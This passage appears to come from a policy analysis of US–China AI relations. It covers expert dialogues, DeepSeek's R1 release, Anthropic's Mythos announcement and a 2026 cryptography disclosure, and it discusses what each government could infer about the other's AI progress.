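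Chinese officials have their own reasons for caution. In Geneva they complained about American restrictions, and the latest controls came the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. They could reasonably ask whether Washington wants China to test its models more slowly while American companies stay ahead.

### Unofficial dialogues

Experts have often discussed AI risks in more detail than officials have. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its participants have worked on a shared glossary of AI terms, which addresses the kind of confusion that the term "SI incident" could cause.

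Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together leading scientists, including Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao from China. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed several limits that no AI system should cross. For example, a system should not be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had also held private talks with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023.

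These meetings can continue when governments are not speaking, as they did after the official Geneva talks lapsed. Participants can also explore ideas without committing anyone to them. But most participants do not know what secret government projects can do, and those who do cannot disclose it. They can therefore more easily develop a shared understanding of what could go wrong than correct a mistaken estimate of a rival's strength.

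It is difficult to show that discussions among experts have changed policy. The best candidate is the Lima promise about nuclear weapons, which resembles ideas that had circulated among experts for years. But the United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise about their own forces in 2022, and American officials had been urging China to do the same. Beijing may have agreed because of those requests, because of advice from its own experts, or because it had never intended to give AI control of nuclear weapons. The resemblance between expert and official statements can't show which explanation is right, though private records of the Chinese decision could.

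### What each side learns without an agreement

The two countries learn far more about each other's AI from companies than from diplomats. Leading Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, so American researchers can test those models and study how they work, though they learn nothing about models the developers keep private. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights secret, but they sell access to their models and publish long reports on safety tests. Chinese researchers can learn a good deal about what American models do, and can train their own models on the answers, but they can't examine the weights.

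#### DeepSeek's reasoning model

DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, with a paper on how it trained the model. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several difficult tests. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, this came to roughly $5.6 million.

American officials could infer that at least one Chinese laboratory was closer to its American rivals than many had assumed, despite export controls. The $5.6 million figure left out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips, so officials could not conclude from it that anyone could build such a model for that amount.

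DeepSeek's release wiped almost $600 billion off the market value of the chipmaker Nvidia on 27 January, and Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. Some Americans took the release as proof that export controls had failed, while others, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, argued for stricter ones. In April the US government began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier controls.

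These events do not establish that news of a close rival sped up the race. Washington had been tightening its controls since 2022, so it might have restricted the H20 anyway. It later loosened controls too, and by November 2026 China could buy the more powerful H200 under licence. The dates can also mislead. Trump announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American AI data centres, one day after the release of R1, but it wasn't a response to R1 because its backers could not have planned it overnight.

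#### Anthropic's Mythos announcement

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in widely used software. The company held the model back from general release and gave selected companies access so that they could repair their products. This announcement inspired Ding's model of safety warnings.

A Chinese official could infer from the announcement that an American company had reached this level, and that Chinese laboratories might be able to reach it by similar methods. The official would also learn that software used in China probably contained many undiscovered flaws. Repairs to widely used programs would protect Chinese users who installed them, but each published repair would give attackers a clue to the flaw's location. The announcement did not show how Anthropic had trained the model or whether American intelligence agencies were using it.

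The best-documented reaction was in the United States, where Bloomberg reported that Bessent and the chairman of the Federal Reserve had called in the heads of large banks to discuss the danger. Five months later, Bessent was leading an AI dialogue with China. Mythos may have made him more interested in such a dialogue, but neither Xinhua nor the Chinese commerce ministry gave it as a reason for the talks, and the two governments had already announced new channels for dialogue in May. Ding's model explains why a warning like this could lead a rival to speed up, but it is not evidence that any Chinese laboratory did so.

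#### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, but they said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

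The companies disclosed very little, but a rival could still learn a lot from it. Suppose its cryptographers thought that each of ten widely used algorithms had a 1% chance of having a weakness that AI could find. They learn from the announcement that at least one of the ten has such a weakness. If they can rule out two and have no reason to suspect any one of the other eight more than the rest, the chance for each of the eight is at least 12.5%. A search that looked hopeless might now seem worthwhile. The two companies' independent success also suggests that a third developer with a strong enough model could do the same.

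Officials in Beijing have to consider the more worrying possibility that the American government knows how to read some of their encrypted messages, or may soon find out. The companies' assurance about the public does little to address that fear, and a denial from Washington would be hard to believe, because any intelligence service with such an ability would want to hide it. By contrast, the Americans briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid.

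The documented responses are mostly defensive. Both companies moved up their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. The US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch three days before the public statement, so the statement cannot have prompted that advice. China could reduce its exposure by switching sooner, whether or not it believed the Americans, but this would not protect encrypted messages that a foreign government had already recorded.

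The September agreement does not clearly cover a discovery of this kind. No AI system malfunctioned or attacked anyone, so either government might not regard it as an incident. Yet the discovery could frighten a rival more than most malfunctions would. To explain it fully, Washington would have to reveal the methods that the companies are withholding.
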